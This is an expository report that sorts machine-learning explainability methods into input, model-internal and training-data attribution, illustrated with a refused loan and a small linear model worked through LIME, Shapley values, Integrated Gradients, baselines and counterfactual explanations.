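# A taxonomy of explainability methods: local explanations, model internals and data influence

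## Models, predictions and what counts as an explanation

Explainability methods are techniques for finding out why a machine-learning model produces the outputs it does. They are needed because such models learn their rules from examples instead of having people write them. A credit-scoring network, for instance, learns in training how to separate good borrowers from bad ones, and in a large model the learned rule consists of billions of numbers that a person can't understand by reading them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers often sort explainability methods into three groups: those that explain an individual prediction, usually in terms of its input; those that study the model's internal mechanics; and those that trace behaviour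 back to the training data.

### How training produces a model

A model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the chance of repayment. The output for one particular input is a prediction, even when it concerns something already present, such as the animal in a photograph. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the function as f_θ(x). The input is x = (x₁, …, x_d), where each xᵢ is one input feature, such as the applicant's income, debt ratio or number of late payments. θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function, and a different θ would give the same application a different score.

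Training sets the model's parameters. The bank gathers training examples, each pairing a past application with the outcome of the loan. For each example, the training procedure compares the model's output with what happened, and a loss function expresses the mismatch as a number, which is high if the model gave a very high chance of repayment to someone who then defaulted. The procedure changes the parameters slightly to reduce the average loss, and repeats this step many times. Because only the loss guides these changes, a rule that works for a bad reason, such as using a postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, survives as easily as a good one. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) traces the demand for explanations to the gap between what training optimises and what people care about, which includes ethics and legality that are hard to write into a formula.

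The direction of each change comes from a gradient, a list of slopes that each give the rate at which a result changes when one quantity moves a little and the others stay fixed. During training, the result is the average loss L and the quantities are the parameters. One step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the gradient and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Explainability methods also use gradients, for example to measure how a model's score changes with its inputs. If an extra €1,000 of income would raise an applicant's score by about 0.01, the slope of the score with respect to income is about 0.01 per thousand euros. This slope may be different for another application.

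Many of the models that people most want to explain are neural networks, which compute in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a simple non-linear function to them. The results are the layer's activations, and a neuron is the unit that produces one of them. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes the activations of layer ℓ for an input x as a vector a_ℓ(x) with one entry per neuron. After training, the parameters are the same for every applicant, but the activations differ between applications.

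A language model takes text as input instead of a form. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model returns a probability for each token that could come next. If the bank fed an applicant's covering letter to such a model, the letter's tokens would be the input features.

### Three questions about one refused loan

Suppose the network scores an application below the bank's cut-off and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant asks why, which could mean at least three things.

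A bank's refusal of a loan application can be explained by input features, parts of the network or training examples. The first kind of explanation describes what mattered in the application: the debt ratio lowered the score a lot, the income raised it slightly, and the length of time at the current address made no difference. The second describes what happened inside the model. Perhaps a group of neurons responds when several late payments follow soon after the opening of a new account, and their activations lower the score. The third identifies the past cases that led the model to refuse, for instance a few hundred loans that went bad in one regional recession, without which the same application would have passed. All three explanations could be true at once. They can also differ in scope, since each kind can cover a single refusal or the bank's refusals in general.

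None of these answers can replace another. Barez and colleagues note that input methods identify which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output, while training-data methods attribute behaviour entirely to the data and leave out the internal computation. In a medical case that Lipton retells from 2015 work by Caruana and others, a model for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. "Asthma lowered the score" correctly answers the input question, but a doctor who read it would suspect a bug. The model had learned from past cases in which patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment and died less often. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that made the score low. Even a list of the responsible records would have helped only someone who knew how the hospital had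 treated those patients.

### Explanation and faithfulness

In a draft technical specification on explainability, the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) define an explanation as the expression of a "rationale" or a "justification" in a form that humans can understand. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification is information sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not it played any part. For example, "Your debts exceed 40 per cent of your income" might justify refusing a loan under a bank's lending policy, even if the model's score depended on the applicant's postcode. A method meant to explain a model must provide a rationale, so an explanation in this narrower sense is an account, in terms a person can follow, of what led the model to its output.

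Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. They give the example of a text generator that developers train on human-written explanations and attach to a model. The generator produces fluent reasons, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's computation. The harm is greatest where people act on the explanation, as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying reasons describe how the model reached it.

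Jacovi and Goldberg also reject two natural ways of measuring faithfulness. Asking people to rate explanations cannot work, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Testing whether people perform better when given explanations does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

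The remaining way to test an explanation is to change the model's inputs. If an explanation ranks the debt ratio first, an investigator can replace that entry with a neutral value and see whether the score moves. Replacing the entries at the bottom of the ranking should leave the score nearly unchanged. Researchers have turned this test into two measures: comprehensiveness, the effect of removing the top-ranked inputs, and sufficiency, the effect of keeping only those inputs. Faithfulness is therefore how well an explanation matches what the model does, as tested by such interventions. A known weakness of the test is that it works best when each input contributes independently, which is often not the case. For example, if a network refuses anyone with either high debt or many late payments, it will still refuse an applicant who has both after the investigator neutralises one of them, so each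 input will look irrelevant when tested alone.

Barez and colleagues argue that two models may compute the same outputs from the same inputs in radically different ways. They reject the assumption behind some evaluations, which Jacovi and Goldberg state without defending, that models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Changing the application can therefore test a claim about the application, but testing a claim about a group of neurons requires changing those neurons.

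No explanation is likely to pass every test, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness is a matter of degree, which researchers should assess for a particular model and task or a particular region of inputs. In practice, researchers are often less rigorous. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 56 per cent as claiming to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11 per cent as containing any formal definition of what explainability was supposed to achieve. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them. They add that faithfulness is usually necessary but never sufficient. For example, "Your finances mattered" is a faithful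 explanation of most loan refusals, but it is too vague to be useful.

### Explaining afterwards or building for explanation

A post-hoc method explains an already trained model. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, built so that a person can read some explanation directly from its computation. Credit scoring is the standard example. Lipton reports that the scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability, so the weights show which features count and in which direction.

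Lipton doubts that linear models are necessarily easier to interpret than neural networks. Nobody can keep track of a weighted sum of thousands of inputs, and a compact neural network may then be more transparent. The weights also depend on which other inputs the model includes. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has indicators of old age, infancy and weak immunity. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing. They cite attention, a mechanism by which a network weighs the parts of its input against one another. Several researchers had treated attention weights as a ready-made explanation before others questioned their faithfulness.

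Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but say that no interpretable formulation of large language models is known, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools. The post-hoc methods they list include some for each of the three questions about the loan, so a post-hoc method is not necessarily about the input.

### Shared words and separate communities

Authors do not agree on what to call the field. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some distinguish explainability from interpretability and others use the words interchangeably, often following the habits of their discipline. Official definitions also conflict. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses explainability for how a system works and interpretability for what its output means, whereas ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) uses interpretability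 for understanding how the technology works. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers and found no consensus either. ISO/IEC (2025), in the published version of the specification, complain of "terminological inconsistency" and use explainability as the umbrella term. From here on, this report likewise uses explainability for all three questions, and interpretability only in set phrases such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "interpretable by design".

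Part of the confusion comes from three research communities that, as Zhang and colleagues find, have developed their methods largely in isolation and use different terms for similar ideas. Explainable AI has roots in the 1970s, when MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. By 2020 the field's best-known products for neural networks were saliency maps, which mark the pixels or words with the most influence on an output. Mechanistic interpretability began partly as a reaction against those maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits, subnetworks that carry out a particular task, from saliency methods. This group turned from images to language in 2021. Language-processing researchers had run their own workshop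 on the workings of networks since 2018, and, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) recounts, many of them accused the newcomers of rediscovering existing methods. Data-centric AI, the effort to improve AI systems through their data more than through the model, became popular through a campaign by Andrew Ng and others, according to Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric AI*, though *The Principles of Data-Centric AI* (2022) points out that the work itself is older than the label. Most of that work, such as labelling and cleaning data, has nothing to do with explanation. The exception is data valuation, which measures how much each training example contributes to the model's performance. Far fewer papers trace outputs to training data than study inputs or model internals. In the count by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 19 per cent of papers dealt with mechanistic interpretability, 18 per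 cent with saliency maps and other scores for inputs, and 2 per cent with tracing outputs to training data.

"Feature" is the word most likely to mislead a reader who moves between these literatures. In explainable AI it usually means an input feature, such as the debt ratio. In mechanistic interpretability it means something inside the network, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses there: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an entry in a dictionary of patterns that a second network extracts from the activations, and a node in a circuit. Here, "internal feature" means a pattern or direction in the activations that researchers take to stand for something, such as "signs of recent money trouble", which appears nowhere on the application form. "The most important feature was debt" could therefore mean that changing one box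 on the form moves the score, or that suppressing one pattern of activations does, and evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second.

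## The three-way division and what each part claims

Zhang and colleagues define three kinds of attribution, one for each question about the refused loan. Each definition starts from a trained model f, an input x and the output f(x) to be explained. Feature attribution gives every input feature xᵢ a score φᵢ(x) for its effect on that output. Component attribution gives every component cₖ of the model, which may be a single neuron, a layer or a whole circuit, a score γₖ(x) for its role in producing the output. Data attribution gives every training example x⁽ʲ⁾ a score ψⱼ(x) for its influence on the output through training. For an application form with 20 boxes and a network of 300 neurons trained on 50,000 past loans, the three attributions for the refusal are lists of 20, 300 and 50,000 numbers.

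All three lists concern one output, so the groups have the same scope and differ in the kind of thing they score. The term "local explanations" therefore fits all three groups, although people often use it for the input methods.

The definitions do not specify what a score measures. It could be the change in the output when a factor is removed, the slope of the output for a very small change in the factor, or a share of a total. The definitions also cover less than most people mean by an explanation. An account of how two neurons together detect recent money trouble would help explain the refusal, but it falls outside the definitions because it is not a list of scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of input methods, treats attribution as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into contributions, and counts rules, examples and counterfactuals as other kinds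 of explanation.

Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard for the study of internals. They define mechanistic analysis as work that examines the model's internal parts and establishes cause and effect by intervening on them. A printout of all 300 activations for the refused applicant would not qualify, since it establishes no causes. Data attribution does not qualify either, but they include it in their survey partly because researchers increasingly combine the two methods. Researchers use mechanistic analysis to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to check it.

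### Who uses the division, and in what words

Several research teams sort methods in nearly the same way. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly et al., 2022) tested one family of methods from each group. *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2024), *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) and *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) organise their surveys of methods for large models around the division. Zhang, Lakkaraju and Adebayo (2025) taught it in *Explain AI Models*, a tutorial at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model built to provide all three kinds of attribution.

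The agreement is less independent than it looks, because two of the tutorial's presenters also co-wrote the definitions above, and the third, Julius Adebayo, is an author of both the 2022 study and the Steerling work. But the surveys come from other teams, and their wording differs more.

| Source | Input | Inside the model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | input features | model components | training data points |
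| Adebayo and colleagues | feature attribution | concept activation | training point ranking |
| Wu and colleagues | model predictions | model components | training samples |
| *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* | feature attribution | model components | example-based explanation |
| Yang and colleagues | raw features | knowledge in the model | samples in training, fine-tuning and few-shot learning |
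| Madsen and colleagues | input tokens | human-understandable concepts | similar training data |

The input column hardly varies. Wu and colleagues name the group after the model predictions it explains, but define its methods as measuring the importance of each input feature.

Some methods for explaining a model's internals score parts of the network, and others score concepts that a person would recognise. Madsen and colleagues write the model's score for an output token as ℓ = Σφ_c + ρ, where φ_c is the contribution of concept c and ρ is the part of the score that the concepts do not account for. Neuron scores may need no such remainder, but people may be unable to interpret an individual neuron.

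The data column varies most, because "example" has several meanings. Madsen and colleagues retrieve the training examples that the model represents most similarly to its output, and they state that they do not claim influence. A past loan can closely resemble the new application without having changed the model much, for instance if the model already predicted its outcome well when training reached it. Yang and colleagues include few-shot learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples into the prompt. These examples change no parameters and reach the model as input tokens, so they are input features under the definitions of Zhang and colleagues. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* groups data influence with counterfactual explanations, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if you owed €3,000 less". Counterfactual explanations like this one make a claim about an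 altered input, which people can check without the training data.

Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods for PyTorch models, also has three groups, but different ones. In Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, primary attribution evaluates the contribution of each input feature to the output, which is feature attribution in almost the same words. Layer attribution evaluates the contribution of each neuron in a given layer, so it is component attribution restricted to one layer. Neuron attribution evaluates the contribution of each input feature to the activation of one hidden neuron. Because it explains that activation rather than the model's output, it falls outside the definitions of Zhang and colleagues. None of Captum's three groups covers training data, but the library has tools for it, which the *API Reference* lists separately under "Influential Examples".

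### One prediction, three exact splits

The differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to check by hand. It has two input features and the form f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with no intercept, meaning no constant added to every output. There are two training examples:

- A has the input (1, 0) and the target 2.
- B has the input (1, 1) and the target 3.

Example A requires w₁ = 2. Example B requires w₁ + w₂ = 3, so w₂ = 1. The fitted model is f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, and for the new input (1, 2) it predicts 2·1 + 1·2 = 4.

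The 4 splits by input feature into the two terms of the sum, 2·1 = 2 for x₁ and 1·2 = 2 for x₂. Captum offers this calculation as Input X Gradient, which multiplies each input feature by the slope of the output with respect to it. In a linear model, that slope is the weight. Replacing one input feature at a time with the baseline 0 gives the same scores, since f(0, 2) = 2 and f(1, 0) = 2, a drop of 2 in each case. The scores are equal although w₁ is twice w₂, because x₂ is twice x₁ in this input. The slopes alone, 2 and 1, instead measure how much the output would rise if x₁ or x₂, respectively, rose by 1.

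To split the 4 by training example, write the weights as a combination of the training inputs:

(2, 1) = 1·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1), or 1 times A plus 1 times B.

No other pair of multipliers works. The prediction is 1·(A·x) + 1·(B·x), where the dot product A·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. For x = (1, 2), A·x = 1·1 + 0·2 = 1 and B·x = 1·1 + 1·2 = 3, so example A contributes 1 to the prediction and example B contributes 3.

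Researchers call this a representer decomposition. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) derives it for linear models and describes how *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extended it to neural networks by applying it to the last layer, which is linear. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (2023) splits a training example's score into a global importance, which does not depend on the new input, and a local importance, which is the example's similarity to that input. If the multipliers here correspond to global importance, A and B have the same global importance, and B scores higher only because its dot product with (1, 2) is larger.

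To split the 4 by component, the model needs some components. Suppose a programmer rewrites it as a network with two hidden units, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and output weights of 1.5 and 0.5. The result is the same function, because

1.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂.

For the input (1, 2), h₁ = 3 and h₂ = −1, so the hidden units contribute 1.5·3 = 4.5 and 0.5·(−1) = −0.5 to the output. Setting h₂ to 0 would raise the output from 4 to 4.5.

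All three splits are exact, since 2 + 2, 1 + 3 and 4.5 − 0.5 each equal 4. They are compatible because each divides the whole prediction among different things. Adding scores from different lists would therefore be a mistake, as would concluding that B mattered more than x₂ because 3 is larger than 2.

The lists are related, though, because each hidden unit's contribution comes from the two input features, and so does each training example's. For h₁, the 4.5 is the sum of 1.5·1 from x₁ and 1.5·2 from x₂. The following table splits every row this way.

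| | Through x₁ | Through x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit h₁ | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Hidden unit h₂ | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| **Both hidden units** | **2** | **2** | **4** |
| Training example A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Training example B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Both training examples** | **2** | **2** | **4** |

The feature attributions, 2 and 2, are the column totals in both halves of the table, and the component and data attributions are the row totals. The totals alone aren't enough to recover the entries. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) identifies this gap in each kind of method: feature attribution doesn't show where in the training data the model learned its decisive features, and data attribution doesn't show which aspects of the training examples matter. Here the feature scores show that x₂ contributed 2, but not that all of it came from B. The data scores show that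 B contributed 3, but not that 2 of the 3 came through x₂.

This arithmetic depends on the model being linear. When features interact, as in the network that rejects anyone with either high debt or many late payments, scores computed one feature at a time generally don't add up to the output, so a method needs a rule for dividing the joint effect among the features.

### A test: function, implementation or training history

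The example suggests that we can tell the groups apart by what a person must know to work out an explanation. This test is inferred from the arithmetic above, not taken from the literature.

The split by input feature requires knowing only the function, that is, which output goes with which input. The outputs for (1, 2), (0, 2) and (1, 0) are enough to calculate it. The split by hidden unit requires knowing how the network computes the function. If the programmer had used x₁ and x₂ themselves as hidden units, with output weights 2 and 1, every prediction would be the same, but the hidden units would contribute 2 and 2.

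The split by training example requires knowing how the model learned the function. If we replace B with another training example, C, which has the input (0, 1) and the target 1, training on A and C again produces f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, with the same weights. But the weights are now 2 times A plus 1 times C, so A contributes 2·1 = 2 and C contributes 1·2 = 2. A's contribution has doubled, although neither A nor the finished model has changed. Inspecting the finished model therefore cannot reveal whether B or C was in the training set.

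| Version of the model | By input feature | By hidden unit | By training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 2 | 4.5 and −0.5 | 1 and 3 |
| Same function and training, different hidden units | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Same function and hidden units, different training data | 2 and 2 | 4.5 and −0.5 | 2 and 2 |

Two thought experiments can classify an explanation from an unfamiliar method. The first replaces the model with another that gives the same output for every possible input. If the explanation has to stay the same, it is about the function. If it could change, the second experiment leaves the model and all its parameters unchanged but supposes that different training produced them. If the explanation could still change, it is about the training history. Otherwise, it is about the implementation.

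Some input methods are already designed to meet the condition for explanations of the function. Zhang and colleagues list it among the axioms behind Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. The axiom, called implementation invariance, requires that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Other input methods fail the condition, including guided backpropagation, which Captum files under primary attribution. It discards negative gradients as it works backwards through certain hidden units, so two networks that compute the same function with different hidden units can receive different scores. By the test, these scores are partly about the implementation, even though they are attached to pixels or words.

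Training history includes the starting weights as well as the data. Suppose the bank's engineers remove B and train on A alone. Any model with w₁ = 2 fits A perfectly, whatever w₂ is, because x₂ is 0 in A. For the same reason, training by gradient steps never changes w₂. If both weights start at 0, training ends with f(x) = 2x₁, which predicts 2 for the input (1, 2). If w₂ starts at 5, training ends with f(x) = 2x₁ + 5x₂, which predicts 12. With B included, both starting points lead to the same model, which predicts 4. Removing B therefore lowers the prediction by 2 or raises it by 8, depending on where training started, while B's contribution in the representer decomposition is 3. Asking what share of the 4 belongs to B is thus different from asking what the model would predict without B, although both questions are about training history.

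In *TRAK*, which presents a data attribution method, Georgiev, Park and colleagues write the output as f(x, S), a function of the input x and the training set S. The starting weights would be a third argument. In *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB)*, a workshop on tracing behaviour to its causes, Nguyen, Malladi and colleagues take a similarly broad view of training. They name training data, model subcomponents and algorithmic choices as the factors to study, and leave out input features. By the test, algorithmic choices belong with training data, since they too can change how a model came about without the change being visible in the result.

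### What access each kind of explanation needs

Explaining the function requires at least being able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. Three queries were enough for the small model. For the loan application, removing each of the 20 entries in turn takes 21 queries, including one for the original form. An applicant could run them through a web page if the bank displayed the score.

Many input methods nevertheless use the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that gradient methods require access to the parameters and work only on models whose slopes can be calculated. But a slope is a property of the function. In the small model, f(1, 2) = 4 and f(1.01, 2) = 4.02, so two queries are enough to find the slope of 2 with respect to x₁. Access to the weights makes the calculation faster, especially with thousands of input features, but the result still doesn't explain the model's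 internals.

Explaining the implementation requires access to the model's internals. An investigator must be able to read the activations for a given input and, to test a causal claim, change them while the model runs. Barez and colleagues note that outsiders often lack this access when a model is deployed as a black box. Component methods are also inherently model-specific, as Zhang and colleagues note. In the small model, a score for h₂ is meaningless once the programmer has chosen other hidden units.

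Explaining the training history requires the training data and usually the model's weights. The representer decomposition uses both but needs no further training. A claim about what would have happened without a training example takes more work to check, because the direct way is to remove the example and retrain the model. Doing this for each of the bank's 50,000 loans would mean training 50,000 more models. Most data attribution methods therefore estimate the result of retraining, and researchers often judge those estimates against the results of actual retraining.

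Someone with the training data, the code and every random choice made in training could in principle reproduce a model's weights, and anyone with the weights can compute its outputs. These steps can't be reversed, because many networks compute the same function and many training sets can produce the same network. If a company publishes a model's weights but keeps its training data private, outsiders can study the function and the implementation, but they mostly cannot determine which data caused a behaviour.

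## Explaining an individual prediction by its input

An explanation by input describes how a single output, f(x), depends on the input features x₁, …, x_d, while the model's parameters stay fixed. An image classifier returns a score for every class, so the user has to choose which score to explain, usually the highest.

Most methods explain how a prediction depends on its input by comparing it with the model's output on altered inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of a prediction relative to a second input x′, the baseline. They argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. Designing such a method therefore requires choosing how to represent the absence of an input feature, which altered inputs to run through the model, and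 how to turn the results into scores.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model that imitates the original near one input. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing random sets of parts. A removed word disappears from the text, and a removed patch turns grey.
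3. Run the original model on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original input, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear model g that makes Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(m))² as small as possible. Here m is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy kept.

The coefficients of g are the scores. LIME also limits how many parts can have a nonzero score, so that people can read the result.

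For the small model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ and the input (1, 2), replacing removed entries with 0 gives four possible copies of the input. The model returns 4 for the full input, 2 with either entry removed and 0 with both removed. The function g(m) = 2m₁ + 2m₂ matches all four outputs exactly, so LIME gives scores of 2 and 2 however it weights the copies.

The weights matter once input features interact. For example, the network that refuses anyone with either high debt or many late payments follows the rule r = p + q − pq, where p is 1 for high debt, q is 1 for many late payments, and each is 0 otherwise. An applicant with both problems has r = 1, and removing either problem alone leaves r at 1. Suppose LIME uses each of the four copies once and halves the weight for every removed entry. The best linear fit, with an intercept, is g = 4/9 + p/3 + q/3, so each problem scores 1/3. If every removal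 instead divides the weight by ten, each problem scores 1/11. The scores differ only because the user changed the setting for "near".

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear fit may be unfaithful if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. The choice of parts can also rule out the right explanation. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, for example, no list of present and absent patches can explain why. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because copies far from the input get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting LIME explanations introduces several sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

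### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value is a rule for splitting joint effects among input features. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The method starts with every feature absent and adds them one at a time in a random order. It credits each feature with the change in output when that feature is added, and the feature's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all orders. Under the refusal rule, whichever problem is added first raises r from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

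In general, let v(S) be the model's output when only the input features in the set S are present. Then

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. (The same formula can divide an output among components or training examples.)

Lundberg and Lee built SHAP on this rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They considered all methods that explain a prediction as the sum of a constant φ₀ and one term per input feature, and set three conditions. The sum must equal the model's output (local accuracy). An absent input feature must score zero (missingness). If the model changes so that an input feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall (consistency). Only Shapley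 values meet all three. The LIME fit above violates local accuracy, since its terms add to 4/9 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 10/9 for an applicant whose r is 1.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. The bank's 20-box form has 2²⁰ subsets, about a million, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* puts the practical limit at around 20 input features. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's weighted fit recovers the Shapley values if π takes a particular form, and their Kernel SHAP uses this fit to estimate them from a sample of subsets. These weights are infinite for the full and empty sets, so the fit must be exact for both. In the refusal example, the two scores must therefore add up to 1, and by symmetry each is 1/2. A later algorithm called TreeSHAP quickly computes exact values for models that are collections of decision trees.

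The uniqueness theorem doesn't specify how to compute v(S), and the choice matters a lot in practice. The interventional version fills in the absent entries with values from a baseline or from other people's forms, regardless of the present entries. The conditional version averages over people who share the applicant's present entries. Suppose a model uses only debt, and postcode perfectly predicts debt in the bank's data. The interventional version gives postcode a score of 0 because the model doesn't use it. The conditional version splits the credit equally between postcode and debt, because knowing the postcode is as good as knowing the debt.

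The survey reports that researchers disagree over this choice. Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, arguing that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues object that the interventional version tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as a large mortgage with no income. The interventional version seems better for an applicant who wants to know what the model did. An auditor who suspects that debt is a proxy for postcode has reason to look at the conditional version too.

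### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to every input feature at once. Zhang and colleagues note that computing it takes only one or a few passes through the network, whereas removing d features one by one takes at least d passes. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which produced the scores of 2 and 2 for the small model.

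Slopes can mislead where a function flattens out. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example equivalent to f(x) = min(x, 1) for positive x, which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays level. At x = 2, the slope is 0, so the gradient method gives x no credit, even though the output is 1 and would be 0 if x were 0. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

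IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is 1/2 and the score is 2 · 1/2 = 1. Integrated Gradients is complete, meaning that its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. The researchers found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total to within 5 per cent of f(x) − f(x′), and they advise users to check that the two roughly match.

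Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. Any path between them gives a complete attribution, but different paths split the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable input features alike. Averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, can also achieve this. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value all along the line. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2 because neither can raise the minimum alone. The researchers call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

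Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) re-establishes uniqueness with four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods. Someone who accepts one of those sets has a principled reason to use integrated gradients, but no axiom specifies which baseline to use.

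### The baseline problem

In the small model, LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all give xᵢ the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), because the input features don't interact. So any difference between the rows below comes from the baseline.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5), the average training input | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

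With the baseline (0, 0), the two input features are equally important. With (1, 1), x₁ has no importance, because x₁ = 1 in both the input and the baseline. Each row is a correct explanation of why the output is 4 instead of the output at that baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. This often causes problems. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the model recognises an animal by its black stripes. On a loan form, an income of zero is far from neutral. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists alternatives, including the average input, a blurred copy of the image and an average over many baselines drawn from the training data. None is right for every purpose. A refused applicant may want a comparison with someone the bank narrowly approved, whereas a developer looking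 for a bug may prefer the average applicant.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different outcome, without assigning scores. Formally, it is an input x* that the decision rule accepts and that is as close as possible to x. Suppose the bank approves anyone for whom the small model returns at least 5. The model returns 4 for the applicant at (1, 2). Raising x₁ to 1.5, raising x₂ to 3, or moving to (1.4, 2.2) would each be enough for approval.

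A counterfactual doesn't require choosing a baseline, but it does require choosing a measure of distance, which determines which of these is closest. If distance is the sum of the changes, the first is closest, at 0.5 against 1 and 0.6. If it is the straight-line distance, the third is closest, at about 0.45. A practical method also has to exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger, and put income and years at an address on a common scale.

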